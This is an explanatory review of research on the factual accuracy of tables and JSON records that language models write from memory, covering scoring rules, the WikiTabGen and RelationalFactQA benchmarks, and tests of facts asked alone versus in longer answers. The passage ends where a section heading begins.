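# How table size, numbers and topic popularity affect the factual accuracy of language models' structured outputs

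## What a model recalls from memory, and how a generated table is scored

People increasingly ask large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, for structured output, meaning an answer in a fixed form such as a table, a list of facts, or a record in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Someone might ask for every film an actor made between two dates, or for the revenue of fifty companies over ten years. Each cell is a claim that is either right or wrong. Several groups of researchers have measured how often the cells are right. They mostly find more errors when the table is large, when the cells hold numbers or dates, and when few texts cover the subject, but they disagree about how strong each effect is. They disagree partly because they test different models and subjects, and partly because they count correct answers in incompatible ways.

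### Recall and reading

A language model writes in tokens, which a case study on the JSON Schema website defines as strings of characters. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It does not look up facts at any point in this process. When a model writes that Vienna covers 414.87 km², it produces the digits a few at a time, picking each group because training on a very large body of text made it probable after the preceding text.

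A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce using only its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Vienna, area, 414.87 km²), is called a triple. A table row that names a city and gives its area, population and mayor contains three triples about that city.

In a closed-book test the model has no documents, search or other tools, so it can use only its parametric knowledge. If a user pastes in an annual report, or the system first searches the web, the model instead has to find the relevant text in its input and copy from it. Errors in the two settings have different causes. When a closed-book answer contains a wrong figure, the model may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it and failed to produce it. When the model has documents, the search may have missed the right page, or the model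 may have read the wrong line. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tables written from memory, uses only the closed-book setting because retrieval quality and the layout of the supplied text would make it harder to measure what the model itself knows. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, WikiTabGen, built from Wikipedia tables partly because Wikipedia is in the models' training text.

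### Valid form and true values

Software that reads a model's output needs it to follow an exact schema, which specifies the fields in a record, which fields are required, and whether each holds text or a number. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After every token, it sets the probability of any next token the grammar doesn't allow to practically zero. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of a record but not halfway through a field's name. With training alone, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 93% on OpenAI's test of complex schemas, and adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

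However, the grammar contains no facts about the world. If a field must hold a number, the grammar accepts 414.87 and 41.487 equally. OpenAI warns that values in a valid record may still be wrong, and that the output may not even follow the required format if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. In *Structured outputs*, its documentation of the same feature, Anthropic guarantees valid JSON, field types and required fields.

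Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small open models on 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. The constraint raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Content also improved, because some formatting errors make the content wrong too. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the constraint eliminated this error. It did not fix other errors that the schema allowed. One task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search under every setting. Another model requested both but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email. These examples show that an output can fit the schema and still be useless, though 14 hand-made tasks are too few to estimate how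 common such errors are.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, asked 21 models to extract JSON records from passages of text. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but 82.5% of the individual values and 48.6% of the whole records were correct. Some of the 17.5% of values marked wrong differ only in wording, because the scoring is strict (a model that writes "United States" where the key has "American" gets no credit). The researchers also appear to have included their own firm's model, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. It is less of a concern for the gap between fitting the schema and getting the values right, which appears in all 21 models. When the researchers switched on constrained decoding for three models, on 115 meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by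 between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

In practice, constrained decoding can even make valid output less common, because providers support only part of the schema language. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn PDF documents into JSON. Valid output fell from 51% of attempts to 37% when the models ran in the providers' schema modes. All the providers rejected the résumé schema, although the same models had produced valid output for it in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only part of the prompt.

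### Rows, keys and cells

To score a generated table, a researcher has to match its rows to those of the true table. Row order can't be used for this because a model may list the rows differently. Researchers usually match rows by the key column, which is the column or set of columns that identifies each row. Berkovitch and colleagues give the example of a table of the long jumper Susen Tiedtke's results, with columns for year, competition, venue and position. Year and competition together form the key. The year alone isn't enough because in 1993 Tiedtke jumped at both the World Indoor Championships in Toronto and the World Championships in Stuttgart.

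Scoring then takes two steps. The program pairs each generated row with the true row that has the same key, and within each pair it compares cell with cell. A cell counts as correct only if its row has found a partner and its value matches. Three numbers follow:

- Cell precision = correct cells ÷ generated cells
- Cell recall = correct cells ÷ true cells
- Cell-level F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

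F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. If a model returns only one row of a 100-row table, with no errors, its precision is 100%, its recall is 1% and its F1 is about 2%. The formula simplifies to 2 × correct ÷ (generated + true), the form used in *SGR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI search agents.

Row-level accuracy is stricter because a row counts only if all its cells are correct and belong together. Some researchers report the share of true rows that the model got entirely right, and others compute an F1 over rows with the same formula. The strictest measure is the share of tables with no errors.

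### One output, six scores

Suppose someone asks for the rocky planets of the solar system, with each planet's number of moons and diameter. The true table has four rows and three columns, with the name as the key.

| Planet (key) | Moons | Diameter (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 4,879 |
| Venus | 0 | 12,104 |
| Earth | 1 | 12,756 |
| Mars | 2 | 6,792 |

The model returns three rows.

| Planet (key) | Moons | Diameter (km) | Correct cells |
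|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 12,756 | 3 |
| Mars | 2 | 6,972 | 2 |
| Ceres | 0 | 940 | 0 |

The Earth row is fully correct. The Mars row has two digits swapped in the diameter. Ceres is a dwarf planet, so its key matches no row in the true table and all three of its cells count as wrong, even though both values are true of Ceres. Only one of the four true rows is therefore fully correct. With five correct cells, precision is 5/9 (56%), recall is 5/12 (42%), and F1 is 10/21 (about 48%).

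The same table can score differently under different scoring rules. Numeric tolerance, the distance a number may lie from the true value and still count as correct, varies widely between benchmarks. The wrong diameter for Mars is 2.7% too high. Berkovitch and colleagues allow ±0.1% and would reject it. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark for web search agents, allows 5%, and Satriani and colleagues allow ±10%, so both would accept it. Satriani and colleagues' cell score also ignores rows and counts a value as correct if it occurs anywhere among the true cells, so the zero moons of Ceres match the zero moons of Mercury.

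| Scoring rule | Score for the same output |
|---|---|
| Cell-level F1, values in unmatched rows also count, ±10% | 67% |
| Cell-level F1, rows matched by key, ±5% | 57% |
| Cell-level F1, rows matched by key, ±0.1% | 48% |
| True rows fully correct, ±5% | 50% |
| True rows fully correct, ±0.1% | 25% |
| Whole table correct | 0% |

(The top line counts every cell separately, including repeated values.) Any of these could appear in an abstract as the model's "accuracy".

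Real scores vary just as widely depending on whether they are calculated by cell, row or whole table. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents fill large tables from the web. Claude Sonnet 4, as a single agent, scored 57.9% by cell, 31.7% by row and 2.3% by whole table. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a later system of cooperating agents, reached 80.3% by cell on the same benchmark but only 56.5% by row. Closed-book scores show a similar gap. GPT-4.1 scored 0.654 by cell and 0.247 by row on the plain-language questions in RelationalFactQA.

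Row scores are lower than cell scores partly because of arithmetic. If each cell is right with probability p, independently of the others, a row of k cells is entirely right with probability p to the power k. At 90% per cell, a row of five cells is entirely right 59% of the time and a row of ten cells 35% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, a table of 1,000 cells is entirely right only 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong key makes a whole row wrong, but row scores still fall as a table gets wider, even if the model is no worse at any individual fact. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence that width itself causes errors. Cell scores do not have this penalty, so they are the better guide to the effect of table size.

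The score also depends on less visible choices, such as how closely a key has to match and how years are treated. Under exact matching, a model that writes "European Junior" for "European Junior Championships" in the Tiedtke table loses all four cells of that row. Wong and colleagues instead use a language model to pair keys that mean the same thing. Satriani and colleagues reduce dates to years so that conditions on them become numerical comparisons. If the ±10% tolerance also covers years, any year from 1791 to 2189 would be marked correct when the true answer is 1990.

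Invalid output can outweigh every other effect on a score. Ferguson and colleagues found that 4.6% of fields passed when they counted an invalid record as zero, and 72.9% when they counted only valid records. Both figures are correct. The lower one reflects what a user would get from the system, and the higher one leaves out the invalid records, which tended to be the harder ones.

### Blank cells

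A model that does not know a value can abstain: it can leave the cell empty or state that the answer is unknown. This is quite different from hallucination, a false statement given as fact, and for most users it does far less harm. Ferguson and colleagues keep the two apart by distinguishing a field with a value, a field that the model explicitly marks as empty, and a field that is absent from the output. If the document has a value and the field is absent, the error is an omission. If the document has none and the model supplies one, they count a hallucination. (Their use of the word is narrower than the ordinary one. A wrong value for something the document does state goes down as an accuracy error.)

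The standard cell scores do not make this distinction. In an earlier version of the WikiTabGen paper, Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024) treated "none", "n/a" and an empty cell as the same value, and divided by all generated cells, blank or not. They also removed columns with gaps from the true tables, so a blank is almost never the right answer. If the model had left the diameter of Mars empty, its score would still have been 48%, so guessing did not lower the score and might have raised it.

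A model can improve its score by leaving out a doubtful row, but not by marking a value within the row as unknown. Without Ceres, precision in the planet example rises from 5/9 to 5/6, recall is unchanged, and F1 rises to 56%. A schema can also discourage blanks. If it requires a number and doesn't allow an empty value, constrained decoding forces the model to write a number. Developers can avoid this by allowing a null value, as OpenAI does in an example where a task's due date may be missing.

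### Popularity

In this literature, a subject's popularity means how much has been written about it. Models are thought to learn a fact better the more often their training text repeats it. Most companies keep that text private, so researchers usually estimate popularity from page views, the number of facts a knowledge base records about the subject, or the number of times the subject is mentioned in publicly available training text. The many subjects with little written about them make up the long tail.

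Berkovitch and colleagues measure a table's popularity by the average monthly views of the Wikipedia page that contains it. Their tables average 8,449 views a month, and the Tiedtke table has about 500. Page views are easy to collect, but they measure what people read, not what a model saw in training. They also cover the whole page, so an obscure table on a famous singer's page counts as popular even if hardly any other text repeats its numbers. A weak link between page views and accuracy could therefore mean that wide documentation of a table's facts matters little, or only that page views are a poor measure of it.

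## Benchmark tests of whole tables written from memory

Most of the evidence on whole tables comes from two closed-book benchmarks, WikiTabGen and RelationalFactQA. In both, models score lower when the table is larger. Numbers are associated with lower scores in WikiTabGen but have little effect on the two strongest models' scores in RelationalFactQA. Tables on frequently viewed pages score considerably better in WikiTabGen, while the RelationalFactQA paper reports in a footnote that popularity has no effect. The benchmarks use very different tables and scoring rules, which probably explains much of the difference in their results.

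### The WikiTabGen tables

Berkovitch and colleagues built WikiTabGen from an existing collection of Wikipedia tables. They removed tables with nested or composite headers and tables with fewer than ten rows or two columns, then picked 119 of the rest to cover a wide range of sizes and numeric content. Wikipedia's captions are often ambiguous, so they wrote a new description for each table. If a table could grow over time, the description gives dates, as in "George Clooney Films released between 1983 and 2013". Without the dates, a model could lose points for listing a film released after the table was copied.

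The benchmark has 119 tables, 19 for developing the prompts and 100 for testing the models. The test tables average 77.5 rows, 6.9 columns and 453 cells. The median is 48 rows, so some very long tables pull the average up. In the average table, 62% of the columns hold numbers or dates.

The eight models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 2 (13B and 70B) and Llama 3.1 (70B and 405B) from Meta, and Gemma 2 27B from Google. The number before each B is how many billions of weights the model has.

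### Three ways to ask for a table

The simplest method is full-table prompting. The model receives a single prompt with the description, the column names and an instruction to return all the rows at once as a JSON list.

Since the average table is about 1,500 tokens long, Berkovitch and colleagues also tried two methods that split up the work. In row-by-row prompting, the model first lists only the keys, which for the Susen Tiedtke table means every year and competition. For each key, a program then prompts a separate instance of the model for the row with that key, without showing it the other rows. The program then joins the rows into a table.

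Cell-by-cell prompting starts with the same list of keys. The program then sends a separate prompt for every remaining cell, such as one for the venue of the 1987 European Junior Championships. Neither method can recover a competition that is missing from the list of keys. If the list contains an invented competition, the later prompts will be about an event that never took place.

The Tiedtke table has ten rows and two non-key columns. Generating it takes one prompt with the full-table method and, if the model lists ten keys, 11 prompts row by row or 21 cell by cell. A table of close to average size, with 78 rows and seven columns, would take 79 prompts row by row and 469 cell by cell if one column is the key. The models generate about the same number of tokens with all three methods, but the two-stage methods need far more input tokens because each prompt repeats the description and columns.

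The next table gives F1 in per cent for the four best models. The last two columns give F1 for the keys alone.

| Model | Full table | Row by row | Cell by cell | Keys, full table | Keys, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.4 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 48.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 40.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.1 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.4 | 21.6 | 20.2 | 46.8 | 53.2 |

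Splitting the task into two stages helped the two GPT models and hurt the two Llama models. GPT-4o gained the most, largely because it listed more of the rows. When prompted for the whole table, it found only 35.8% of the true keys, with a precision of 66.0% (the share of the keys it wrote that were right). When prompted for keys alone, it found 53.9%, and its precision fell only to 60.8%. This suggests that one problem with long tables is that the model stops too soon. Llama 3.1 70B's key score hardly changed, so Berkovitch and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the two-stage methods significantly improve the keys for all models.

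Cell-by-cell prompting did worse than row-by-row prompting for all four models. This is surprising if long answers are the main source of error, because a prompt for one cell has the shortest answer. For Llama 3.1 405B, F1 on the non-key cells fell from 19.8% with full-table prompting to 15.9% row by row and 12.3% cell by cell. One possible explanation is that the rows already written in a full table set the unit, date format and level of detail for later rows, while a prompt for a single cell lacks that context.

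A further test fits this explanation. The researchers added the first row of the true table to the prompt as an example and left that row out of the scoring. The example raised Llama 3.1 405B's non-key F1 from 15.5% to 19.9% with row-by-row prompting and from 19.2% to 25.2% with full-table prompting. Row-by-row prompting with the example thus scored about the same as full-table prompting without it. Some of the errors in the main results therefore probably occurred because the model failed to guess what a column should contain. However, the example did not improve GPT-4o's score with row-by-row prompting.

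The best method also depends on the size of the table. For Llama 3.1 405B, full-table prompting worked best on tables of 101 to 250 cells, and row-by-row prompting worked best above 250. Berkovitch and colleagues found a different threshold in the 2024 version of the paper, which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two Llama 2 models. The three methods were about equal up to 500 cells, and the two-stage methods did better above that.

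### Missing rows and wrong cells

Llama 3.1 405B with full-table prompting achieved the best score in WikiTabGen, 25.4%, under the more lenient of two scoring methods. This method converts the generated cell and the true cell into vectors that represent their meaning, and accepts the generated cell if the vectors' cosine similarity is at least 0.5. Under exact matching, with a tolerance of ±0.1% for numbers, the same model scored 23.4%. The lenient method adds only two points, so differences in wording explain few of the wrong values. Precision was 36.0%, so about one in three of the cells the model wrote was right, and recall was 22.7%.

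Its F1 was 48.8% for keys and 19.8% for the other cells. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a non-key cell can count as correct only if its row has the right key. To separate the two kinds of error, Berkovitch and colleagues gave the models the true keys and asked them to fill in the other cells row by row.

| Model | Non-key F1, model's own keys | Non-key F1, true keys |
|---|---|---|
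| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.7% | 22.9% |

(The overall F1 rose even more, for example from 20.7% to 45.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, but it counts the supplied keys as correct answers, so it is less informative.)

With the true keys, non-key F1 about doubled for every model. This is roughly what one would expect if a model finds half the rows unaided and would fill in the missing rows about as well as the ones it finds. But the best model still reached only 30.9%, so even with the right key in a prompt that asked for only one row, it got about seven in ten of the other cells wrong. Someone who already has a list of companies and years and wants a model to fill in the figures is in much the same position, because supplying the list does not make the figures more accurate.

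### Size, numeric share and page views in WikiTabGen

To see which tables are hardest, Berkovitch and colleagues grouped the 100 tables by number of cells, then by share of numeric columns, then by monthly page views. They compared the groups' average F1 for the four best models, using full-table prompting.

Accuracy varies most clearly with table size. F1 falls for all four models from the smallest tables (20 to 100 cells) to the largest (more than 1,000). Scores range from about 35% to about 5% across the models and size groups. Both the keys and the other cells are less accurate in larger tables. The decline is smaller with row-by-row and cell-by-cell prompting, which suggests that some of it comes from writing the whole table in one answer.

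For numeric columns, the overall range is narrower, from roughly 28% to 14%, including differences between models. F1 generally falls as the numeric share rises. According to the researchers, the numeric share lowers only the score for non-key cells, so the models find the rows about as easily as in any other table but then fill in the wrong figures. This is evidence that the values themselves are the difficulty, but it doesn't explain much about why. Later evidence on numeric errors addresses that question more directly.

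The tables are grouped by their pages' monthly views, from at most 100 to more than 10,000. F1 rises with page views for both keys and other cells, within an overall range of roughly 5% to 30%, but the most popular group scores slightly lower than the group below it. The researchers attribute this to census tables in the top group, which are hard for the models. These tables may be obscure even when their pages, such as the article on a large city, are widely read.

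In the 2024 version, Berkovitch and colleagues reported the opposite result and used similar tables to explain it. Tables made up entirely of numbers scored slightly higher than tables with a large numeric share. They explained that the all-number tables were demographic tables with the year as the key, which models find easier. The two explanations can both be right. Census years follow a regular sequence, so a model can list them without having memorised the table, while the counts next to them are hard to recall. In a table with two columns, year and population, correct years alone would give an F1 of 50%.

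Models get keys right more often than other cells, and keys make up a larger share of a narrow table. Narrow tables therefore get higher overall scores even if a model's accuracy on each kind of cell is the same at every table width. With Llama 3.1 405B's average scores of 48.8% for keys and 19.8% for other cells, a two-column table with one key would score about 34% and a ten-column table about 23%. The scores for keys and for other cells also each fall with table size when measured separately, so the share of keys explains only part of the decline in overall scores.

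### RelationalFactQA

RelationalFactQA contains 696 questions, each with a verified table as its answer. Satriani and colleagues generated 71% of the questions automatically from YAGO, a large public knowledge base. They took the rest from three existing collections of database questions, keeping only databases on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Common topics include Nobel laureates, chemical elements, search engines, video game publishers and airports.

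The answers in RelationalFactQA average 27 rows and 5.3 columns, or about 136 cells, but most are much smaller. A quarter have at most three cells, three quarters have at most 45, and the largest has 4,500. A typical answer would therefore fall at or below the bottom of WikiTabGen's smallest size group.

The researchers tested nine models in three ways. They asked each question in plain language, then as a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. In the third method, which they call chain-of-thought, the model supplies a broader set of data, and ordinary code does the filtering and calculation. In all three, they kept prompting the model for more rows until it returned an empty answer, which should reduce the early stopping seen in WikiTabGen.

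The next table shows the results for plain-language questions. The last two columns give the average of the cell and row scores, first for questions whose answers contain only numbers and then for questions whose answers contain only text.

| Model | Cell F1 | Row score | Number-only answers | Text-only answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.440 | 0.076 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.487 | 0.085 | 0.170 | 0.236 |
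| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.481 | 0.155 | 0.134 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.537 | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.339 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.557 | 0.107 | 0.225 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.225 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 0.606 | 0.150 | 0.215 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.393 | 0.397 |

The chain-of-thought method raised GPT-4.1's cell F1 to 0.693, the best in the study, but lowered its row score from 0.247 to 0.174. The 0.247 was the highest row score for any model under any method, and it is the basis for the paper's headline finding that models do not exceed 25% accuracy.

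Satriani and colleagues examined 100 questions on which GPT-4.1 had an imperfect score under all three methods. In 43 of them, the scoring program had marked down a value that meant the same as the true one, such as "USA" for "United States of America". In 41, the model had misinterpreted a column. For example, when asked for the "origin" of hydrogen, it gave the Greek roots of the name, but the correct value was "primordial", meaning that the element has existed since before the Earth formed. An answer could have more than one kind of error. A better scoring program and clearer column names would have raised the scores without changing the model.

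The researchers report that the row scores of the three best models fall as either the number of columns or the total number of cells increases. For most models, the row score peaks at two or three columns. Cell F1, however, holds steady or rises with more columns.

Since row scores fall with width in any case, this decline is weak evidence that wide tables cause errors. The steady cell score doesn't show that width is harmless either, because it gives credit for values in the wrong row and so would miss it if wider tables led models to mix up rows. Satriani and colleagues believe that models struggle to assemble facts they know, but they base this mainly on separate tests. In one, a model got a county's area wrong in a table but right when asked for it alone.

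GPT-4.1 scored highest on questions with no condition, such as a request for every row of a table. It averaged 0.845 on these in plain language and 0.995 with chain-of-thought, compared with about 0.4 to 0.5 on questions with a condition. A condition can only remove rows from an answer, so this result complicates the idea that larger answers are harder. Only ten questions have no condition, so the exact scores mean little, but selecting the right rows may be harder for a model than listing all of them.

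Of the 100 answers the researchers examined, 30 had missing rows, and 80% of those 30 involved a numeric condition, especially an inequality such as "greater than". Extra rows appeared in 13 answers. When a question asked for Americans born in 1937, for example, GPT-4.1 included Americans born in other years and listed 1937 as the birth year for all of them. A numeric condition in the question can thus lead a model to write a wrong number, even if the model could have given the right one.

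### Numbers under two scoring rules

In RelationalFactQA, seven of the nine models score clearly lower on number-only answers than on text-only answers when the question is in plain language. For the other two, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B, the gap is less than half a point. With chain-of-thought, these two do better on numbers than on text, by 0.530 to 0.464 for GPT-4.1 and 0.439 to 0.383 for Qwen3. The scoring rules differ enough to produce much of this result by themselves, so it is not strong evidence that stronger models have overcome the difficulty with numbers that WikiTabGen found.

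| | WikiTabGen | RelationalFactQA |
|---|---|---|
| Error allowed in numbers | ±0.1% | ±10% |
| Dates | Full date must match | Reduced to the year |
| Text | Exact, or similar in meaning | Spelling may differ by up to 10% |
| Row matching for the cell score | By key | None |

The ±0.1% rule tests whether the model has memorised a number, while the ±10% rule tests whether it knows the approximate size. Satriani and colleagues open their paper with an example in which 8,500 square miles is a wrong answer for the area of Maricopa County, Arizona, which they give as 9,224. The answer is 7.8% too low, so it would count as correct in their benchmark.

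Years benefit even more if the ±10% tolerance also applies to them, since almost any modern year would then pass. Text gets much less leeway. For example, "USA" and "United States of America" count as a mismatch because they differ by far more than a tenth of their letters. The researchers note that such mismatches were rare among numbers. Number-only answers also tend to have fewer columns, which helps their row scores. No question asks for more than four numeric columns, while some ask for six text columns.

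The smaller models do markedly worse on numbers even though all of these choices favour numbers, which makes that result more convincing. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 often give roughly the right quantity, as the loose rule requires. It is unclear whether they could also get within 0.1%, which matters more for a balance sheet or a drug dose. Anyone with the models' saved answers could find out by scoring them again at several tolerances, but neither paper reports such a comparison.

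### Why popularity matters in only one of them

Satriani and colleagues measure popularity by backlinks, the number of links to a subject's Wikipedia page, averaged over the rows of each answer. In a footnote, they say they checked that popularity has no impact on their experiments, but they give no figures. In the introduction, they list "less common facts" among the things that make models do worse. Both statements can be true if a well-known subject can have little-known facts, but they give no breakdown of results that would show this.

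The researchers probably found no popularity effect because they selected subjects that models were likely to know. They kept databases whose subjects appear on Wikipedia, and chose types from YAGO, such as cities and countries, for the same reason. If nearly all the subjects are well documented, differences in popularity among them may not matter much. WikiTabGen covers a wider range, including tables on pages with fewer than 100 views a month, and most of its popularity effect is below the top group. Among its most viewed pages, scores fall slightly as views rise. Both results could therefore be right if popularity matters up to some point and very little beyond it. Studies that count how often a fact appears in training text test this idea better than either benchmark does.

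### Can 100 tables separate the three factors?

Berkovitch and colleagues conclude that tables are harder when they are larger, more numeric or less popular. This is a fair description of their 100 tables when each factor is considered separately. It is weaker evidence that each factor lowers accuracy by itself, because the factors may be correlated. Long Wikipedia tables, for example, are often lists of results or statistics, which are full of numbers. If large tables also tend to be numeric, the size curve includes some of the effect of numbers, and vice versa. The researchers do not report how strongly the three factors are correlated or how each curve looks when the other two factors are held constant.

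This clearly happens with the census tables, which are numeric, have keys that are easy to guess, and in some cases appear on very popular pages. The researchers attributed a bump in one curve in 2024 and a dip in another in 2025 to such tables, so a table's subject affects the scores in a way that none of the three measures captures.

The number of tables is also small. If 100 tables were spread evenly over five size groups, each group would have 20. If the F1 scores of individual tables have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a plausible guess, the average of 20 tables has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 6. The decline with size is probably too large to be chance. The numeric decline is less certain, since the whole range on that chart is about 14 points. Four models show the same trends,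 which is some reassurance, but all four wrote the same 100 tables, so a few unusually hard tables in one group would lower all four curves together.

A regression with all three factors would help, and the data are public, but 100 tables may be too few for precise estimates. It would be better to vary one factor while keeping the facts the same, for example by asking for the first 10, 50 and 200 rows of one table and scoring the same ten rows each time. RelationalFactQA has more questions, but its main results have the same limitation as WikiTabGen's because its number-only and text-only questions concern different facts and may differ in size and difficulty.

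The results are also hard to extend to specialist subjects. Both papers mention finance and medicine as reasons for studying tables, but neither tests clinical records or company accounts. Both groups deliberately used facts that do not change over time, and Satriani and colleagues excluded prices. Unlike Wikipedia's tables, a hospital's records or a small firm's accounts might not be in any training text, in which case a closed-book model would have no basis for its answers.

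### Newer models

The models tested in WikiTabGen date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest in RelationalFactQA, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from April 2025. Neither benchmark appears to have a published rerun on models from 2026. The scores almost certainly understate what current models can do. In WikiTabGen, Llama 2 70B scored 9.4% under exact matching, and Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, scored 20.0%. Current models may well have improved by as much again. It is much harder to predict whether table size, numbers and topic popularity still make the same difference to accuracy.

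*REAP* (2026), a related study that does not use tables, tests a method for building knowledge bases from a model's memory. The method asks a model for all the objects that belong to a subject and relation, such as everyone who has won a given award. *REAP* reports that recalling the facts and writing valid JSON in a single step is especially difficult when the list of objects is large or the answer is an exact quantity, such as an area or a seating capacity. WikiTabGen found the same two weaknesses. But the models in *REAP* were small, and some of their errors came from trouble with the output format. With a two-stage method that included reasoning, Mistral-24B reached an F1 of 0.65 and Gemma-2-9B 0.51 on the validation questions. The remaining gap suggests that better prompting reduces formatting errors, while recall still depends on the model.

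*ListQA* (2026) tests how accurately models list three to eight facts from memory. Every model scored higher on lists of three than on longer ones, but usually by only one to three percentage points, and adding items beyond the fourth seems to make little difference. Length has a much weaker effect here than table size has in WikiTabGen, partly perhaps because the models are better, but more obviously because the lists are short. Even a list of eight items is shorter than the shortest table in WikiTabGen, where accuracy falls steeply between tables of a few dozen cells and tables of a thousand.

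## The same fact asked alone and inside a longer answer

If a model gets a cell wrong because it never learned the fact, the user needs a better model or a document that contains it. If the model knows the fact but fails to produce it in a long answer, asking for less at a time may be enough. Researchers try to tell these two causes apart by asking for the same fact twice, once alone and once as part of a longer answer.

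### How much of the decline is arithmetic

Like row scores, whole-table scores decline partly because more cells have to be right at once. If a model gets each cell right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 90% of five-cell rows entirely right, but only 6.5% of tables with 135 cells, about the average size in RelationalFactQA. It would need 99.5% accuracy per cell to get half of those tables entirely right. This is partly why GPT-5.5, with web search, scored 92.8% on *Ko-WideSearch* for finding the right items but got only 19.3% of whole tables right.

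If errors instead clustered so that 2% of tables were wrong in every cell and the rest were perfect, accuracy per cell and the share of perfect tables would both be 98%. To test whether a model gets worse at individual facts as its output grows, researchers have to score the same cells in outputs of different sizes.

### Counties and footballers

Satriani and colleagues made this comparison in two small tests. The first produced their example of Maricopa County, whose area a model got wrong in a table but right when asked for it alone. When they asked only for the names and states of US counties, the results were nearly perfect. When they added an area column, the model returned 51 of the 3,246 expected rows. Three of the 51 had a false combination of county and state, and 40 had a wrong area.

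The missing rows are the much larger problem. The model had just listed the counties, so adding one column cannot have removed them from its memory. This is good evidence that a model can fail to produce facts it has stored. The evidence about the areas is weaker, because the researchers give only one example of asking about a county again and don't report how often the second answer was right.

The second test varies the number of columns. In their introduction, Satriani and colleagues write that accuracy on a fixed attribute, such as the state, falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.2 as the number of requested attributes rises from one to fifty, wherever the attribute appears in the table. Their appendix reports a smaller drop on different data. They asked for the 23 footballers in Italy's Euro 2016 squad, first with surnames alone and then with more and more columns, such as date of birth and goals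 per season, and scored only the surnames. GPT-4.1's F1 fell from 1.0 with one column to 0.516 with 53. The 0.2 may come from another model, but the two accounts also contradict each other on whether position matters. In the appendix, surnames were most accurate in the first column and became less accurate as the researchers moved them towards the middle of the row.

A model that listed eight of the 23 players correctly and then stopped would score an F1 of 0.516 (2 × 8 ÷ (8 + 23)). The drop may therefore come from missing rows again, with every surname that did appear correct, and may have little to do with memory. With 53 columns, the full table has 1,219 cells, and the paper mentions that models sometimes reached their token limit and left the JSON unfinished. The effect of position is harder to explain this way. It may arise because, when the surname comes late in a row, the model has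 to write clubs and goal counts before naming the player. If so, putting the key column first should help.

### Five questions asked together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares single questions with short lists of questions in a much larger experiment. It introduces a benchmark, SLAQ, covering 600 Wikipedia topics, half among the most viewed pages in their categories and half among the least viewed. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini generated five short-answer questions from the article, plus one long question that asks for all five facts. The long question on the Punic Wars, for example, asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all the questions by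 hand.

The tests covered 16 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, both when asked for each fact alone and when asked for it inside a longer answer. All but the two smallest did better when the questions came one at a time. In nearly every model, the two answers were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts. If a model got a random 40% of facts right in each format, the results would match 52% of the time.

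When the two answers agree, usually both are wrong, as must be the case when accuracy is below 50%. In those cases the model probably lacks the fact. The remaining 22% to 27% of facts are the ones that matter for the question of recall, and the models got most of them right alone and wrong in the long answer. Some of these disagreements are judging errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched a human annotator's verdicts on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its mistakes in the two formats were independent, it would find a disagreement on about 12% of facts even for a perfectly consistent model, and the real disagreement would be roughly 13% to 19%. The correction is probably smaller, since the judge compares both answers with the same reference answer and may make the same mistake twice.

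SLAQ therefore supports both accounts, but mostly the first. In longer answers, small models get some facts wrong that they get right when asked alone, but they get far more facts wrong in both settings.

### Did the order of the questions matter?

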